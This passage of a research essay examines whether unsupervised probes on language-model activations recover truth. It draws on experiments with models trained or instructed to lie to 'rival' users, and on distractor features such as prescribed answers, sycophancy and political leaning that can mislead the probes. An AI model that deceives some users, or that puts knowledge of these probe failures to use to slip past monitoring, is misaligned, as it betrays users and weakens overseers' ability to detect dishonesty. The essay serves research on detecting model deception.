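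| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, larger training steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, original settings | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The probe fitted on both kinds of trial recovers the true bit perfectly, so the information was still in the activations. The probe that scored 0.006 has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, so its low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

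The comparison between the two probes is not entirely fair, because the second had about 700 training examples to the first's 350 or so, and only the second saw labelled rival trials. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. Still, too few examples would more likely produce a ranking near chance than an almost perfectly reversed one.

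The last two rows show that aliasing does not determine what a probe will track. These two models gave every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, so about half of those answers were false. Their ally-fitted probes mostly tracked the truth. In several of the models whose probes reversed at the last layer, ally-fitted probes on earlier layers also reached 1.000. This agrees with what Mallen and colleagues found in their quirky models.

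The true bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. No fixed weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role can produce that reversal, so a linear probe could not have computed the true bit from those two features alone. The activations must contain more than these features.

### One frozen probe against fourteen new ones

In a second experiment, Jayabahu kept Llama-3.1-8B unchanged and gave it 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. This time the answers were plain digits. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference version and tested it, without refitting, on rival trials under the other 14. Its AUROC for the true bit ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. Probes fitted separately on each version's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000.

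Under one of the instructions, the frozen probe and the new one both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so ordinary validation would not have shown which to trust. But on the same rival trials, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the new one 0.080. The model's behaviour didn't explain the difference between instructions. Two of them led it to deceive rivals in about 80% of trials, but their new probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

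A frozen probe can do worse than a new one. In another task, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In the reward-trained Gemma model, a probe fitted on both allies and rivals in the original game scored as low as 0.282 on this task, while new probes reached 1.000 from layer 24.

That task also addresses the main weakness of the original game, where the prompt states the secret bit and a probe may only be reading a stored copy. When an instructed Gemma model had to infer the bit, probes stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000. When the bit was stated, probes could read it by layer 4. Simple copying would not explain the delay. But no model in the inference task deceived rivals reliably, and the information the probes recovered may not influence the answers. Adding the direction to the reward-trained Gemma's activations in the original game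 made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

The invariance argument depends on the choice of environments. A researcher could reword and translate the ally trials indefinitely, and the prescribed answer would pass every invariance test. Presenting the same bit to both an ally and a rival would immediately show that the prescribed answer differs from the truth.

### Salient features and ensembles

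Canavan and colleagues show how often unsupervised methods find such distractors in more realistic data. In the mathematics problems, the sycophancy feature was a sentence saying that a professor favoured one of two solutions, chosen at random. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve either CCS or the top principal component, although it had helped CCS with Alice's opinions on films. An invariance search could reject the professor's opinion in the same way as Alice's, by using two versions of each problem, with the professor favouring a different solution in each.

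It could not do the same for political leaning, which misled most methods on the political statements. Leaning is a property of the statement, so a left-wing claim usually stays left-wing after rewording or translation. The combination of leaning and answer also reverses within a contrast pair, just as the combination of "Banana" and "positive" did.

A similar failure occurred with comments from a news site. The model was prompted to judge whether a comment was sexually explicit, but nearly every method produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. The exception was a method in which the model labels examples, then relabels them over several rounds using its own earlier labels as a guide.

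Canavan and colleagues hoped that combining many predictors would help, since one of them might track truth even if the most prominent did not. They took 128 or 256 random directions or principal components and added up their scores. They tried two ways of setting the weights:

- by consensus: each new direction counts as it is if it agrees with the current total on more than half of the examples, and with its sign reversed otherwise
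- by an easy task: directions that do better on labelled number comparisons, such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", get more weight

Under the second rule, a direction with an AUROC of 1.0 on the number comparisons gets about 20 times the weight of one with an AUROC of 0.7.

Ensembles of principal components matched the accuracy of political statements more closely than the statements' political leaning. In a shorter account of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues note that the ensembles did not succeed on the news comments. No method was reliable on all their tests.

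Neither weighting rule is likely to work against a distractor that usually agrees with truth. Consensus favours whatever most of the directions have in common, so if more of them track popular opinion than truth, the total will follow popular opinion on the claims where the two differ. The easy task doesn't separate truth from the distractors, because they agree on it. People believe that eighty-one is larger than fifty-four, and evaluators accept it, so directions that track truth, common belief and the evaluator's verdict would all get the same weight.

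### Are there only a few truth-like features?

Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, accepts that a model may contain more than one truth-like feature but expects only a few. A model might represent both whether a claim is true and whether a person would think so. Representing what a particular celebrity would think of every sentence would be of little use unless the prompt called for it. One could then list the candidates by finding one feature that satisfies the laws of logic, then another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. Three yes-or-no decisions are enough to choose among eight candidates, and ten are enough for 1,024.

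Farquhar and colleagues think models can represent a great many features, including the beliefs of the many people and groups whose writing they learn to predict.

The disagreement is partly about what to count. An invariance search finds only features that are present throughout its data. This favours Burns, because a model may be able to work out the beliefs of thousands of people without doing so for every sentence it reads. But researchers have already found many directions, though some may be parts of the same feature. Ying and colleagues found five perpendicular directions that each worked well across their domains of truth and deception, and Boxo and colleagues found up to about 100 directions for deceptive arguments.

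Correlated features create a further difficulty, even with only two candidates. Suppose that truth and common belief agree on 90 of 100 claims:

| Kind of claim | Number | Truth | Common belief | Truth − 0.8 × belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and believed | 45 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| False and disbelieved | 45 | −1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| True but disbelieved | 5 | 1 | −1 | 1.8 |
| False but believed | 5 | −1 | 1 | −1.8 |

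The correlation between truth and common belief is 0.8. If the search finds common belief first, the next feature must be uncorrelated with it. The only combination of truth and common belief that meets this condition is the one in the last column (or its reverse). Its sign is right for every claim, so Burns's procedure would succeed.

But if the two features lie along perpendicular directions, a search that favours high variance would start with their sum rather than with common belief, because the sum has nine times the variance of their difference. It would find the difference second. The sum is 0 for the ten disputed claims, and the difference is 0 for the other 90, so neither candidate is truth. This is the block identification problem again, because the search has found the plane that contains truth but not the direction of truth within it.

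Burns also suggests how to choose between candidate features without labels. On questions too hard for any person, a feature that represents human opinion should give a probability close to 50%, while one that represents the model's own conclusion could give one close to 0% or 100%. This might work where people know they don't know the answer, but it would not work for misconceptions or persuasive errors, where people are confident and wrong.

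Another result from Canavan and colleagues suggests that confidence is a poor guide. They mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics. On their measure, 50% means equal confidence about both, and no unsupervised method reached 60%. Some methods separated mathematics from politics instead of true from false. In their shorter account, Canavan and colleagues report that another method classified every politically liberal answer as correct.

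A more basic objection is that a model trained only to predict human writing might not represent truth separately from what people believe. Stories give some reason to doubt this. To predict what happens when Noor serves the milk, a model needs to represent both what is in the pitcher and what Noor thinks is in it. But the writer of the story knows both, so the example doesn't show that a model would represent facts that no writer knew. Burns has suggested that models of the time might represent only what a person would say is true.

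### Does adding environments bring labels back?

A researcher who suspects a distractor can add an environment where it disagrees with truth. Whether this requires labels depends on the distractor.

Ruling out the prescribed answer does not require labels. A researcher can put the same secret bit in an ally prompt and a rival prompt and require equal scores, without telling the search what the bit is. The researcher needs to know only that the bits match and that the model's answers differ. Jayabahu used labels, so the game did not test the unlabelled version. That version would also be limited to deception that a researcher can trigger. A model that deceives without being instructed to may not do so in any of the researcher's prompts, and Jayabahu notes that labelled examples may be missing in that case too.

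Common belief is harder to remove without truth labels, because a list of popular misconceptions already labels those claims as false. But a survey can establish what people believe without establishing who is right. A researcher could use the answers as labels for common belief and erase that feature from the activations with LEACE. In the example with 100 claims, this would leave the last column of the table or its reverse, either of which separates all the true claims from the false ones.

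The drawback is a much weaker signal on ordinary facts. If the resulting scores contained noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, they would misclassify about 34% of the undisputed claims but almost none of the disputed ones. That could be acceptable, since people can already judge most undisputed claims. But the example assumes that the model's representation of popular belief matches the survey, and that truth is the only other stable feature.

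The same approach could apply to evaluators: collect their verdicts, erase the verdicts from the activations and look for what remains. Ideally, that would be the truth the evaluators had missed, but it could also be political leaning or any other feature unrelated to their verdicts. To find out, someone would have to settle some of the disputed claims by other means, such as a calculation, a formal proof or waiting to see whether a forecast comes true. This again requires labels, and although far fewer might be enough, they are harder to obtain because they concern questions that ordinary evaluators get wrong.

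Researchers can use weaker evaluators to test whether a method finds the truth or only what evaluators believe. For example, people without a calculator could judge multiplications for which the researchers know the correct products. If the method recovers the correct products even where these people are wrong, it is finding more than their beliefs. We would still have to assume that it also works where the best available experts are wrong, because no one could check it directly on questions too hard for those experts.

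All these remedies target a distractor that somebody already suspects. Canavan and colleagues point out that unsupervised methods are most useful where no labels exist, which is also where their failures are hardest to notice. A probe that tracks an unsuspected feature could give stable answers across every prompt, persona and language tested, and be wrong on the same claims each time.
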